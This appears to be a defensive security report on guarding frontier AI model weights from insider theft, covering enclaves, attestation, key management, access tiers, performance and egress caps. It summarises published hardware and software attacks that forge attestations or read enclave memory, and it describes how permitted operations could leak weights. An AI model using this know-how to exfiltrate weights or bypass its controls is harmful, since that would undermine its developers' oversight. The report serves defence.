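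On an ordinary host, the KMS checks which machine account is requesting the key, and an administrator can use that account. With attestation, the KMS instead checks which software is requesting the key, so an administrator who alters the serving software cannot get it. RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests a public interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. An enclave applies that limit to operators too.

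The list of approved software becomes as sensitive as the weights. The KMS will give the key to any approved program, even one that writes weights to a log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone with something at stake to be able to audit the source code. An audit isn't enough, because an attacker could tamper with the machine that builds the program. They prefer a reproducible build, in which several parties build the program separately and compare the results. The program contains no secrets, so the company can safely show it to outsiders.

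Encrypted shards can be stored in less protected places, but it is still worth restricting who can download them, because a thief could keep the copies until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption.

### Bringing the accelerators inside

So far, the weights are in the processor's protected memory, but the model runs on the accelerators. There are two ways to extend the protection to the accelerators.

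The better way needs an accelerator with its own enclave. In the simplest version, the accelerator receives the key directly and the host passes along files it can't read, so the processor needs no enclave. In the version NVIDIA sells, an enclave on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator, which decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. The processor's enclave is an entire virtual machine, protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. An attacker intercepting traffic on the PCIe bus, the main threat that CloakLM addresses, sees only encrypted data.

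Hardware firewalls guard the protected region of accelerator memory, and its contents are not encrypted, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) more loosely describes the weights as encrypted in accelerator memory too. The difference hardly matters for a platform engineer with administrator rights, because the firewall blocks access either way, but it could matter for someone who can attack the chip physically.

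If the accelerator has no enclave, the company can attach it to the processor's enclave. It can do this by treating the whole virtual machine, accelerator included, as the enclave, or by having the hardware or hypervisor let only the enclave reach the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is "not airtight", because the weights cross the bus unencrypted. The company has to turn off the accelerator's memory dumps and performance counters separately, and if it treats the whole machine as the enclave, it also has to trust an operating system. Attaching the accelerator this way could stop a platform engineer who works only through software, but a technician with a probe on the bus could still read the weights.

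### Links between accelerators

A large model needs many accelerators, which exchange data constantly while they compute an answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their design, but a frontier company can't do the same.

During serving, the links carry mostly intermediate results, not weights, so protecting the accelerators might seem to be enough. But most of the work in a model is multiplication by tables of weights, and someone who records what goes into a table and what comes out can solve for the table itself. If *X* is a set of inputs, *W* the table and *Y* the outputs, then

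*Y* = *X W*

and as many independent inputs as the table has rows are enough to determine *W*. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, built this limit into a system that splits a model between a user's enclave and a cloud company's accelerators. The user's side receives the results for fewer known inputs than the table has rows, so it can't work out the weights. An eavesdropper on an unprotected link has no such limit. The links also let accelerators read each other's memory directly, which would be a shorter route if a stranger's chip were connected.

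What the hardware does about this depends on its generation:

- **Hopper (H100 and H200).** An enclave can cover a single accelerator. To cover all eight in a server, a mode called Protected PCIe gives the whole group to one customer and treats the links as private because nobody else uses them. It is generally available, according to NVIDIA.
- **Blackwell (B200 and B300).** The accelerators encrypt the traffic on their NVLink connections, which are NVIDIA's fast links between chips. One enclave can cover one, two, four or eight of them.
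- **Rubin.** VentureBeat describes encryption at the scale of a rack, which in this generation holds 72 accelerators.

Yin and Wang confirmed that two enclaves on Blackwell could run side by side on separate groups of accelerators in one server, each seeing only its own group. But whoever administers the host still controls the software that sets the routes between accelerators. The enclave depends on that software but can't check it or its settings by attestation.

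The example fleet has a harder problem because it splits each copy between two hosts. If each host has eight accelerators, Blackwell's link encryption covers the links among those eight but not the links between the two hosts. Accelerators in different hosts can normally exchange data directly over the network, but Asad and Grunseid report that this is blocked when the protection is on. The data has to go through both hosts' processors instead, which is slower, and nobody has published a measurement of how much slower for a model like this one.

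The company could avoid the problem by storing weights in 4 bits, so that the whole model fits on one host. Smaller weights are easier to steal from an ordinary fleet, but with enclaves the change may be worthwhile because it removes the least protected link. The company could also wait for rack-scale hardware.

### Three places for the keys

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS, which differ in who can change its rules.

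| Where the KMS runs | Who could change its rules | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service, in the company's account | Anyone with full administrator rights on the account, and the provider | One stolen administrator account is enough |
| A machine the company owns | The company's key administrators, and anyone who controls that machine | The company must build it well and check attestations correctly |
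| Inside the enclave | Nobody while the enclave runs; afterwards, whoever approves its next version | Hard to build, and the key can vanish if the enclaves stop |

The cloud provider's key management service is the most convenient option because it often supports enclaves already. Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate its weakness with an attacker who takes over a company's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the key that encrypted them. A simple edit to the key's policy then lets the attacker decrypt the weights without touching the enclave.

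If the company runs the KMS on its own machine, an attacker can't edit the key policy through the cloud account. Someone who takes over the KMS machine, or a dishonest key administrator, can still change the policy, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they say this setup eliminates the risk of policy edits by an attacker. Hosts at other sites also have to reach the machine over an outside network.

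If the key stays inside the enclave, no administrator controls it. The enclave generates the key, and its approved code sets the rule for who may have it. But many enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key exists only in protected memory while an enclave is running. In the example fleet, a running enclave could check a new one's attestation and pass it the key. If every enclave stopped at once, the company would have to convert and encrypt the model again from the training checkpoint. This would prolong a fleet-wide fault, which is a serious problem for a public service.

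Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs a key. This could suit a dangerous model on a handful of machines. In the example fleet, repairs and security updates restart about 25 hosts an hour, so the KMS would hardly ever be offline. Logging each key release is more useful there, since any release that doesn't match a newly started host needs an explanation.

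### Three people before and after

An enclave's effect on staff depends on their job. The baseline for comparison is an ordinary fleet, where platform engineers still have administrator rights on the hosts.

| Role | Ordinary hosts | Enclaves, with keys in the cloud account or on the company's machine | Enclaves, with keys inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service on-call engineer | Nothing, unless the repair tool has a flaw | Nothing, even if the tool has a flaw | The same |
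| Platform engineer with administrator rights | The whole model, from one pair | Encrypted shards | The same |
| Key administrator | The whole model, after changing a rule | The whole model, after changing a rule | Nothing without a change to the enclave's approved software |

An enclave changes little for the **service on-call engineer**. On an ordinary host, a bug in the repair tool could give someone who stole the engineer's password a full copy of the weights. If the weights are in an enclave and the tool is outside it, the same bug lets the thief disrupt the service but not read the weights.

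The **platform engineer** loses the most access. An engineer who reads main memory gets encrypted data, and the firewall blocks reads of accelerator memory. The hardware disables debuggers inside the enclave, and changing the serving software changes its hash, so the KMS refuses to release the key. The engineer can still stop or restart the host. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's enclave service, says that operators can also still see the timing and size of traffic.

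Enclaves don't restrict key administrators' access to the weights unless the company moves the key into the enclave. A company that installs enclaves but leaves its cloud KMS unchanged protects the weights from its 40 platform engineers, but not from its six key administrators or anyone who takes over the cloud account.

Where operators still have broad rights, enclaves alone would cut the number of people who can copy the model from 54 to 14, who are the release engineers and key administrators. Where the company has already restricted its operators, the number would fall only from 18 to 14. Moving the keys into the enclave would leave only the eight release engineers, who build the software it runs. They also run the conversion job, which handles readable weights unless it moves into an enclave too.

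The tiers depend on whether a person can read the weights and whether they can change the software that runs beside them. A host administrator in such a fleet can do neither, and so belongs in Tier 1. How soon a company should act on this classification depends on how well the hardware resists attack.

### What operators lose

The features that keep administrators out also make it harder for engineers to find faults. NVIDIA's profiler still runs on a protected accelerator, but it doesn't record the chip's activity, because those records could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid found that the accelerator's fine-grained timers, which are restricted for a similar reason, can return negative durations. They recommend relying on measurements of the processor and overall throughput instead.

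They also found that after some tests an accelerator appeared fully busy while doing less work than normal, which could mislead a night shift. Only a reboot cleared the fault. It made one early test show a 16 per cent slowdown when the true figure was about 2 per cent. In the example fleet, an engineer who sees this pattern should restart the pair before looking for a cause.

Several of the repair tool's actions must change. Only code inside the enclave can now hash a shard or run the test calculation, so the approved program must include both functions. The tool can still use temperatures and error counts from outside the enclave. Crash files from the host should contain no readable weights, which removes one of the easiest ways to leak them.

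Enclaves also have a debug mode that lets engineers look inside. The KMS must not release a real key to an enclave in this mode, or the enclave no longer protects the weights. Engineers can still use debug mode on the test hosts, which hold random numbers instead of real weights, but faults that appear only with the real weights are very hard to study on a serving host.

Software updates become riskier too. Each update changes the hash, so the company has to add the new hash to the KMS's approved list before the first host restarts. If someone forgets, each host will fail to load the model as it restarts. The old hash has to stay on the list until the rollout ends, and then come off so that nobody can get the key with an old version that has a known hole. Pattern Labs and Anthropic hope that one well-designed program will need few changes, but serving software for new accelerators is still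 changing quickly, partly to reduce the cost of the enclaves.

### Throughput, latency and start-up time

Enclaves hardly slow the arithmetic. Yin and Wang ran the same matrix multiplication on a B300 with and without the protection, and the protected run reached 99.8 per cent of normal speed. The slowdown comes from traffic in and out of each chip.

Each command the processor sends to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of output. That adds 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, which is close to the slowdown they measured. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Encrypted links between accelerators are also 10 to 18 per cent slower, and no software setting can avoid that.

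This explains why published results vary so much. Yin and Wang tested popular serving software with its default settings, which assume that the accelerator can copy data and compute at the same time. Enclaves largely prevent this. Changing one setting closed 57 per cent of the gap on one model. The remaining loss was about 1 per cent compared with an unprotected machine on the same setting.

| Test | Hardware and model | Throughput lost |
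|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Four B200s, 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| The same | Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| The same | Eight B200s, same model, short answers | 14% |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | B300 server, 397 billion weights | 1 to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang, 2026 | One B300, models of 26 to 35 billion weights, default settings | 13 to 28% |

In 2025, Biderman, Narayan and Ré tested single H100s in *Mind the Trust Gap*. A model with 32 billion weights lost 0.3 per cent of its throughput, while one with 3 billion lost 22 per cent. Small models lose more because each step involves less computing, so the enclave's fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

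These figures come mostly from interested parties. NVIDIA sells the chips, and its headline figure of 98 per cent of normal performance is higher than most of its own results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. But both groups changed only the protection between paired runs, and their results for large models broadly agree. A loss of 2 to 8 per cent is a reasonable planning figure for a well-configured server, though the loss is larger for short answers.

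In the example fleet, a 3 per cent loss would equal the output of 60 copies, or 120 hosts. Keeping poor default settings and losing 27 per cent would equal the output of 540 copies, or 1,080 hosts. The largest model in these tests has a fifth as many weights as the example model, and none of the tests splits a model across two servers, so the actual loss could be higher.

Users would notice little slowdown. NVIDIA found that each token, or word fragment, took up to 8 per cent longer to appear. It lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but published no figures for it. Asad and Grunseid reported that in one test on a single accelerator, this delay rose from 1,058 to 1,114 milliseconds at low load. With unpatched software on a different model, it rose by 58 per cent at high load.

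Starting a host takes longer, mainly because the weights have to cross an encrypted path. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model onto one protected accelerator with the default loader, but only 8.4 seconds after opening several encrypted channels in advance. At those rates, an example host with eight accelerators would need between 17 seconds and nine and a half minutes to load 125 GB onto each, assuming they don't slow one another down. Biderman and colleagues found that attestation adds only two to six seconds. In the corrupted-output case, the pair would return to service at 03:30 at the latest instead of 03:20, still earlier than with a shell login.

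### Systems in use

Most of the demand for enclaves comes from customers who want to keep their own data private. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC, in which 18 per cent of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 per cent were running pilots. The survey covers all uses of confidential computing, so it is weak evidence of how many organisations use it to protect weights.

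Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is one such service. It runs on processors and accelerators with enclaves, and customers' software encrypts each request so that only the enclave can read it. Cohere promises to keep prompts and responses private even from its own staff, but the *Security Model* makes no similar promise about the weights. The weights are in the same protected memory, so a host administrator probably can't read them there, but a weight owner would also need to know who holds the key and where else the weights are readable.

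Huang and colleagues' research design is a clearer case. It hides the user's text from the cloud company but leaves the weights on ordinary accelerators, where the company's administrators can read them.

Other systems aim to protect weights as well:

- Corvex, a cloud company, launched Secure Model Weights in March 2026. It keeps weights unreadable to whoever owns the machines, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*.
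- Google offers its Gemini models on customers' own premises, using Blackwell's enclaves to protect both the customer's prompts and the model, as IT-Online reports.
- NVIDIA publishes a reference design in which the model's owner holds the keys and releases them only after attestation, and which shields the model from the customer and the machine's operator alike. According to NVIDIA, it is meant for frontier models too.
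- Red Hat, a software company, is developing a similar scheme with the Tinfoil project, which packs the model into an encrypted file that only an attested enclave can open. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) presents this as early work, not a supported product.

These systems mainly protect one company's weights on another company's machines. A frontier AI company that runs its own fleet has to protect the weights from its own staff, who also build the software and manage the keys. The same hardware can be used in both cases, but a company protecting weights from its own staff also has to divide control of the software and keys among them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer design principles for this but do not describe a running service.

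### RAND's conditions for SL4

RAND strongly recommends enclaves, where they are available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it sets three conditions. The enclave must resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside it. The code that runs inside must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit must confirm that the code uses the weights only as needed and doesn't leak them.

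No current product clearly meets all three. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a three-minute physical attack after which the protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can no longer be trusted. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, and a dishonest technician and platform engineer working together could have both.

The condition on keys rules out the usual arrangement, in which a KMS outside the enclave releases the key after attestation. NVIDIA's reference design and Red Hat's scheme work that way. Cohere generates keys inside its enclave, but they protect customers' requests rather than model weights. A company would have to build the in-enclave KMS itself, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that some current enclaves make this difficult.

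Cohere comes closest to running audited code. It publishes the software that runs inside its enclave, so outsiders can rebuild it and compare the result, but it acknowledges that some of the firmware underneath is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026) found proprietary components and undocumented functions in NVIDIA's accelerator enclaves, so outside auditors can't fully check the part that holds the weights during serving.

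Of the three conditions, the example company could do the most about the one on keys. Moving the keys into the enclave would be slow and awkward, but it would require no new chips and would stop the stolen-administrator attack. The company can also audit and sign its own code. It can't fix the accelerator's closed firmware or the physical weakness, so it still has to guard the room, escort technicians in pairs and keep them apart from anyone with administrator rights on the hosts.

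## What enclaves leave exposed

An enclave keeps the weights from the people who administer a serving host, but it makes the company depend more on other people. If the example fleet keeps its keys inside the enclave, only the eight release engineers can still get the weights through their ordinary work. That count is right only if nobody else can influence the enclave's software and the hardware does what its makers claim, and neither is a safe assumption.

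### The people who write, build and approve the software

Because the KMS gives the key to any approved program, the security of the weights now depends on the developers who write the program, the staff who build it and the people who edit the list of accepted hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an "extremely fruitful target" because code planted there later runs beside the decrypted weights.

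One proposal is to let others check the source code, either as shared source, which the model's owner and the company that runs the machines can both read, or as open source, which anyone can read. A frontier company that runs its own fleet is both owner and host, so sharing the code helps only if the reviewers work outside the team that writes it, such as at an external auditor. Publishing the code would bring in more reviewers but might show competitors how the company serves its models cheaply.

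Reviewers also need to know that the finished program matches the source they read. A reproducible build can show this only if every step is repeatable, including compiling the code, assembling the container and packaging the enclave. Where that isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source. Matching builds don't prove that the program is harmless, because two teams with the same tampered compiler would produce the same tampered program. The second team should therefore get its tools separately. At a 2016 security conference, researchers showed that one set of enclave build tools was downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could alter the tools in transit.

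Cloud companies have adopted only some of these controls. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that Google publishes and signs the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines but doesn't publish the source code, so outsiders can't easily tell what the firmware does. Microsoft has published the source of a comparable layer, but outsiders can't confirm that a running machine uses it.

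| Who the company has to trust | What they could do | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the enclave program | Add a function that writes out weights | Source code open to reviewers outside the team |
| Build staff and build machines | Change the program after review | Two separate builds that must match |
| People who approve hashes | Admit an unreviewed program, or readmit an old one with a known hole | Independent approval, and prompt removal of retired hashes |
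| Key administrators | Let another program or account use the key | Keys inside the enclave, or approval from outside the key team |
| Makers of processors and accelerators | Ship a flawed chip, or vouch for a false one | The company's own list of accepted chips, and fast updates |

In the example fleet, the company could divide the eight release engineers into two groups of four, with each group building every release independently. The security chief's staff could then review the source and approve the hash. If the KMS accepts only hashes signed by all three groups, a member of one group who tampers with the program after review needs an accomplice in each of the other two. The developers can stay out of Tier 0 as long as they can only propose changes.

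The company can't divide the hardware maker's power in the same way. Gu and colleagues describe how software that checks an NVIDIA accelerator relies on NVIDIA's online services to confirm that the chip's certificate is still valid and to supply the expected firmware hashes. A company can keep its own copy of the hashes and review any change, but it still has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does. The Ritual engineer also suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the secret material behind their processors' signing keys, which a government could order them to hand over. The engineer admits this is speculation.

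### Risks that come with the technology and risks the company adds

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic risks, which come with the enclave technology, and introduced risks, which come from how a company builds its system. Systemic risks include a processor flaw that lets outsiders read or infer protected memory, a firmware flaw that turns an accelerator's debugging features back on, and a part altered before delivery. The company can't fix these itself, so it has to watch for announcements and install patches quickly. For SL5, RAND recommends a team that searches for unknown flaws.

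A bug in how the enclave program reads users' requests can introduce a new risk. An attacker who exploits it can take over the approved program from inside. The program's hash still matches the approved one, because the hardware measured the program when it started. The company may also find the attack harder to notice, because its monitoring software can't look inside the enclave.

An enclave's measurement, the hash taken at start-up, can be incomplete. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain code. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites research showing that the hash on AMD's enclaves leaves these tables out. A dishonest administrator can therefore run code inside the enclave without changing the hash. Intel's enclaves can include the tables in the hash if they are configured correctly.

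Careful design and testing can remove most introduced risks. Systemic ones have been arriving faster than makers can settle them.

### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Four recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the processor. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap (Underhill, 2025, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). Both worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) extended the approach to current DDR5 servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) then introduced a board that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new.

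Three other attacks, all against AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, need only software. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD processors derives its signing keys. *Mior* (2026) describes a way to leave memory protections switched off while the processor's start-up checks still pass. *SKYFALL* recovers traces of protected data from inside the processor.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment and time | What the attacker gets |
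|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Brief access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Data from protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes | An Intel signing key, which allows forged attestations |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |
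| Shen and Qin, May 2026 | Administrator control of the host | Software only | Forged attestations from AMD's Milan processors, for any firmware version |
| Mior, September 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Software only | Enclave memory, to read or change, and forged AMD attestations |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Physical access and control of the server | A cheap board that takes minutes to install | Forged Intel attestations, and interference with AMD enclaves |
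| SKYFALL | Privileged software on the host | Software only | Data from inside AMD enclaves |

The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from the Ritual engineer. Schneier timed TEE.fail at three minutes, and either time is short enough for a routine repair visit. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000.

These attacks became cheap partly because Intel weakened its memory encryption to cover more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, its earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 MB. The server versions cover a terabyte, but they encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time, and they no longer detect when someone replaces current data with an older copy. An attacker watching the memory can recognise repeated values and work out a short secret, such as a signing key.

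An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge a report that identifies an ordinary machine as an enclave running approved software, and the KMS then sends that machine the key that decrypts the weights. If the KMS accepts any genuine chip, the attacker could repeat this to collect the keys to both halves of the example model. The attacker would still need the encrypted shards to recover the weights.

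TEE.fail also undermined accelerator attestation without breaking the accelerator itself. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged Intel report with an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, and passed NVIDIA's check while running accelerator work with no protection. A KMS that checks the two reports separately will miss this attack. It needs a record of which accelerators belong in which host.

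### How the makers replied

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel still does not promise that its enclaves will stop physical attacks of this type. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption in current processors, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

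That position makes sense for a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company's guards and wants protection from its software. It doesn't help much with theft by insiders, because the people who could install an interposer are those who work inside the building.

AMD's reply to Shen and Qin is less convincing. AMD published a notice about the first step of their attack. For the second step, which extracts the secret, it said no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD designed its signing keys so that breaking old firmware wouldn't let anyone forge reports for new firmware, and Shen and Qin used broken old firmware to forge such reports.

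The result concerns Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and servers with current accelerators usually have newer processors. It can still affect a newer fleet if the KMS accepts attestation reports from every genuine AMD processor, because an attacker could forge one on a second-hand Milan server.

*Mior* and *SKYFALL* matter more to the fleet's staffing because they require only the rights a platform engineer has on an ordinary host. Patches can close individual flaws, but *Mior* interferes with the same part of the processor as an earlier attack, Fabricked. The recent software-only attacks here all target AMD, but Gu and colleagues cite several studies that found flaws in Intel's TDX.

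### Knowing which machine sent the report

Attestation shows which software a genuine chip is running but not who has the chip. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a dishonest operator can produce a valid attestation report from a machine on their own workbench, and proposes adding a statement signed by the cloud company that the machine is in its data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest the stricter rule that only listed processors can receive secrets.

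A related weakness lets an attacker redirect an encrypted connection to another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, where it threatens users' messages. A KMS that relies on the connection to identify the recipient of a key could likewise send the key to the wrong machine.

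A company that owns its hosts can list its chips fairly easily. If each host has eight accelerators, the example fleet's list would contain 32,000 accelerators and at least 4,000 processors. The KMS could refuse chips that aren't on the list, release only the shard assigned to each host, and require a matching restart record from the scheduler. The list will change often as technicians replace chips, and anyone who can edit it belongs in Tier 0.

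The list doesn't help if the thief has extracted the key from a listed host. Intel has published a way for owners to sign a statement that they control a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity and invalidates the old statement. If the company reset the processor after every repair, a key stolen before the reset would stop working. The Ritual engineer says the tools for this haven't shipped yet.

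### Technicians and memory slots

If one in ten of the example fleet's 8,760 yearly failures requires someone to open a host, hosts are opened 876 times a year, or more than twice a day. Each opening is an opportunity to fit an interposer. KU Leuven researchers say an attacker could get access through data-centre maintenance staff and that the attack leaves no trace.

The fleet already checks a repaired host before giving it a key, but attestation alone can't detect an interposer, a board placed between a memory module and its slot, because it doesn't change the software. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory, which monitoring could detect, but DDRop runs at normal speed. A second person therefore has to inspect the memory slots before the case is closed, and photographs would let the security team verify the inspections.

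A technician who fits a board usually also needs control of the host's software. TEE.fail and DDRop both require it, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also notes of DDRop. The Ritual engineer calls such attacks loud because someone has to bring in equipment, get past the guards, install it and retrieve the data without a colleague noticing. The technician could get control of the software with a platform engineer's stolen password instead of a willing colleague's help, so administrator rights on a host still matter when the weights are in an enclave.

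### Readable weights in accelerator memory

Manufacturers exclude different physical attacks for different parts of the machine. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, covers an attacker who taps the bus or removes an accelerator, but not one who opens the chip's package to probe its memory.

That exclusion matters because the memory probably holds readable weights, according to Yin and Wang and to Jain and colleagues. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell adds the memory encryption the older H100 lacks, but its experiments didn't include a Blackwell accelerator, so a company should plan for the weights to be readable.

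Reading the memory this way would still be very hard, and Gu and colleagues say an attempt would probably destroy the chip. But the SL5 draft calls for tamper protection around accelerator memory, because SL5 is meant to stop states that can afford to destroy many chips.

The processor's enclave is an easier target. The weights pass through it in readable form during loading, and it is authorized to configure the accelerator. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the processor's enclave also defeats the accelerator's protection. An attack like Mior could therefore expose the weights without attacking the accelerator directly.

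Gu and colleagues also found that a program on the host could still read 1,042 of an H100's control fields, or 0.02 per cent of the total. Details of commands sent to the accelerator were also visible, though the commands' contents were encrypted. None of this revealed weights, but NVIDIA hasn't documented what many of those fields do.

### Permitted operations that leak together

Thiergart and colleagues identify a gap that no current accelerator closes, which is that operations that are each authorised and harmless may leak data when combined. For example, one approved program might copy a block of accelerator memory from one place to another, and another might send a finished answer back to the processor. Running the first on a block of weights and then running the second would send out those weights. Checking each program's signature doesn't prevent this, because both signatures are valid.

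The serving software inside an enclave controls which programs run and in what order. An outsider would need to exploit a bug in that software to change the order, but a release engineer could change it in the next version.

The draft describes two remedies. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require the company to trust the processor. The accelerator controls its own memory, and its firmware attests to each task and to the order of tasks. Blackwell, by contrast, depends on the processor's enclave to isolate its memory and verify code. The second remedy is to fuse operations into larger programs, then verify that none of these programs can leak data, alone or in combination.

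A company can start fusing its programs now, but task-sequence attestation has to come from the chip makers, and such features take years to develop, according to the draft. Fusing also suits serving, since the accelerators repeat much the same steps for every token. It takes extra engineering, because the company would have to verify the programs again whenever it changed the model's architecture or tuned the software for speed. The company can track its progress by counting the separate programs its accelerators will accept, since each extra one adds combinations to check.

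### Which operators an enclave excludes

Asad and Grunseid describe weights in an enclave as protected the entire time, on the processor, the bus, the accelerator and the links between chips. If that protection were complete, a company could give host administrators any rights. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, disagrees with using enclaves to remove the need to trust the host. "No security layer has ever been bulletproof," she writes in a passage the Ritual engineer quotes. In her view, enclaves are useful because they make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over its customers' data.

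How well an enclave protects weights from an insider depends on the type of insider. On an ordinary host, a curious engineer or someone with a stolen password can read the weights with a few commands. With an enclave, the same person needs an unpatched flaw or a board in a memory slot, along with the skill to use it, which would stop most insiders.

Enclaves would not reliably stop an insider working for a state. The Confidential Computing Consortium says enclaves should make attacks uneconomic, but $1,000 of attack equipment costs very little compared with a model that cost $78 million or more to train. Against such an insider, the company relies on guards, inspections and the difficulty a state would have in recruiting two people, all of which it would need even without enclaves.

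Host administrators should therefore stay in Tier 0 for now, although a perfect enclave would put them in Tier 1. The software attacks of 2026 required only the rights that a move to Tier 1 would give 40 people. Platform engineers in the example fleet have already lost those rights, and an enclave is a second barrier behind that restriction.

The company can test each part of this on hosts that hold marked random numbers instead of weights.

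| Operator | Does the enclave exclude them? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Service on-call engineer | Yes, even if the repair tool has a bug | Give testers the tool with its checks switched off |
| Host administrator | Yes, unless the hardware has an unpatched flaw | Give testers full control of the host and the published attack code |
| Technician working alone | Yes, in most cases | Fit a harmless dummy board and see whether the inspector finds it |
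| Technician and host administrator together | No | Request a key from a genuine enclave outside the fleet; the KMS should refuse |
| Key administrator | Only if the keys are inside the enclave | Have one administrator try to add a hash alone |
| Release engineer | No | Plant a harmless change in one of the two builds and see whether the comparison stops it |

Passing the host administrator's test covers only the processor model and firmware that the testers used, so the company should repeat the test whenever researchers publish a new attack. It should also configure the KMS to refuse keys to hosts with outdated firmware. Otherwise, a host that missed an update would keep receiving keys while anyone with administrator rights could use a published attack against it.

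## Limiting and checking what leaves the fleet

None of the barriers described so far stops every insider, and a release engineer can reach the weights even inside an enclave. But anyone who steals the weights over the network has to move a very large file out of the building, so a company can limit how much data leaves and check what that data contains. Both measures apply equally to a dishonest engineer, an outsider with a stolen password, and malicious code in the serving software, but they don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

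Volume limits work because the weights are much larger than any answer. The example model's weights take up 2 TB and a 500-word answer takes up about 2.7 KB, so the weights are as large as roughly 750 million answers. A serving host also receives far more than it needs to send, since it downloads a 1 TB shard and returns only text.

### How quickly a busy service could send its own weights

At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that limits all data leaving a protected set-up, which can range from one device to a whole data centre. Its example limit is 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For the example model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3.2 KB a second. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy the model.

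A public service sends far more than this. Suppose each copy of the model produces 20,000 tokens a second across all its users, and each token takes up 4 bytes as text. Each copy then sends 80 KB a second, 25 times the SL4 allowance, and would need 289 days to send 2 TB, the size of the weights. The fleet's 2,000 copies together send 160 MB a second, or 2 TB every three and a half hours. In a year, they send about 5,000 TB, 2,500 times the size of the weights.

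A 4-bit copy of 1 TB halves these times, and RAND's planning size of 200 GB cuts them by a factor of ten.

| What the thief can use | Rate | 2 TB | 1 TB | 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SL4 example allowance | 3.2 KB/s | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| All the answers from one copy | 80 KB/s | 289 days | 145 days | 29 days |
| 1 per cent of the fleet's answers | 1.6 MB/s | 14 days | 7 days | 35 hours |
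| All the fleet's answers | 160 MB/s | 3.5 hours | 1.7 hours | 21 minutes |

If the company based the SL4 allowance on the 200 GB figure, the allowance would fall to about 80 tokens a second, enough for roughly one chatbot answer at a time.

### Caps at SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND's SL3 caps cover only some uses of the weights. Researchers who run their own code on the weights should together extract less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year, or 20 GB for the example model. RAND suggests a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour, or 3.5 GB a year, which is within the cap. It also suggests giving each of up to 50 accounts a quota of 1 GB a month, but together those quotas would allow 600 GB a year, well over the cap. All 50 account holders are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who took over their accounts could extract 200 GB in four months.

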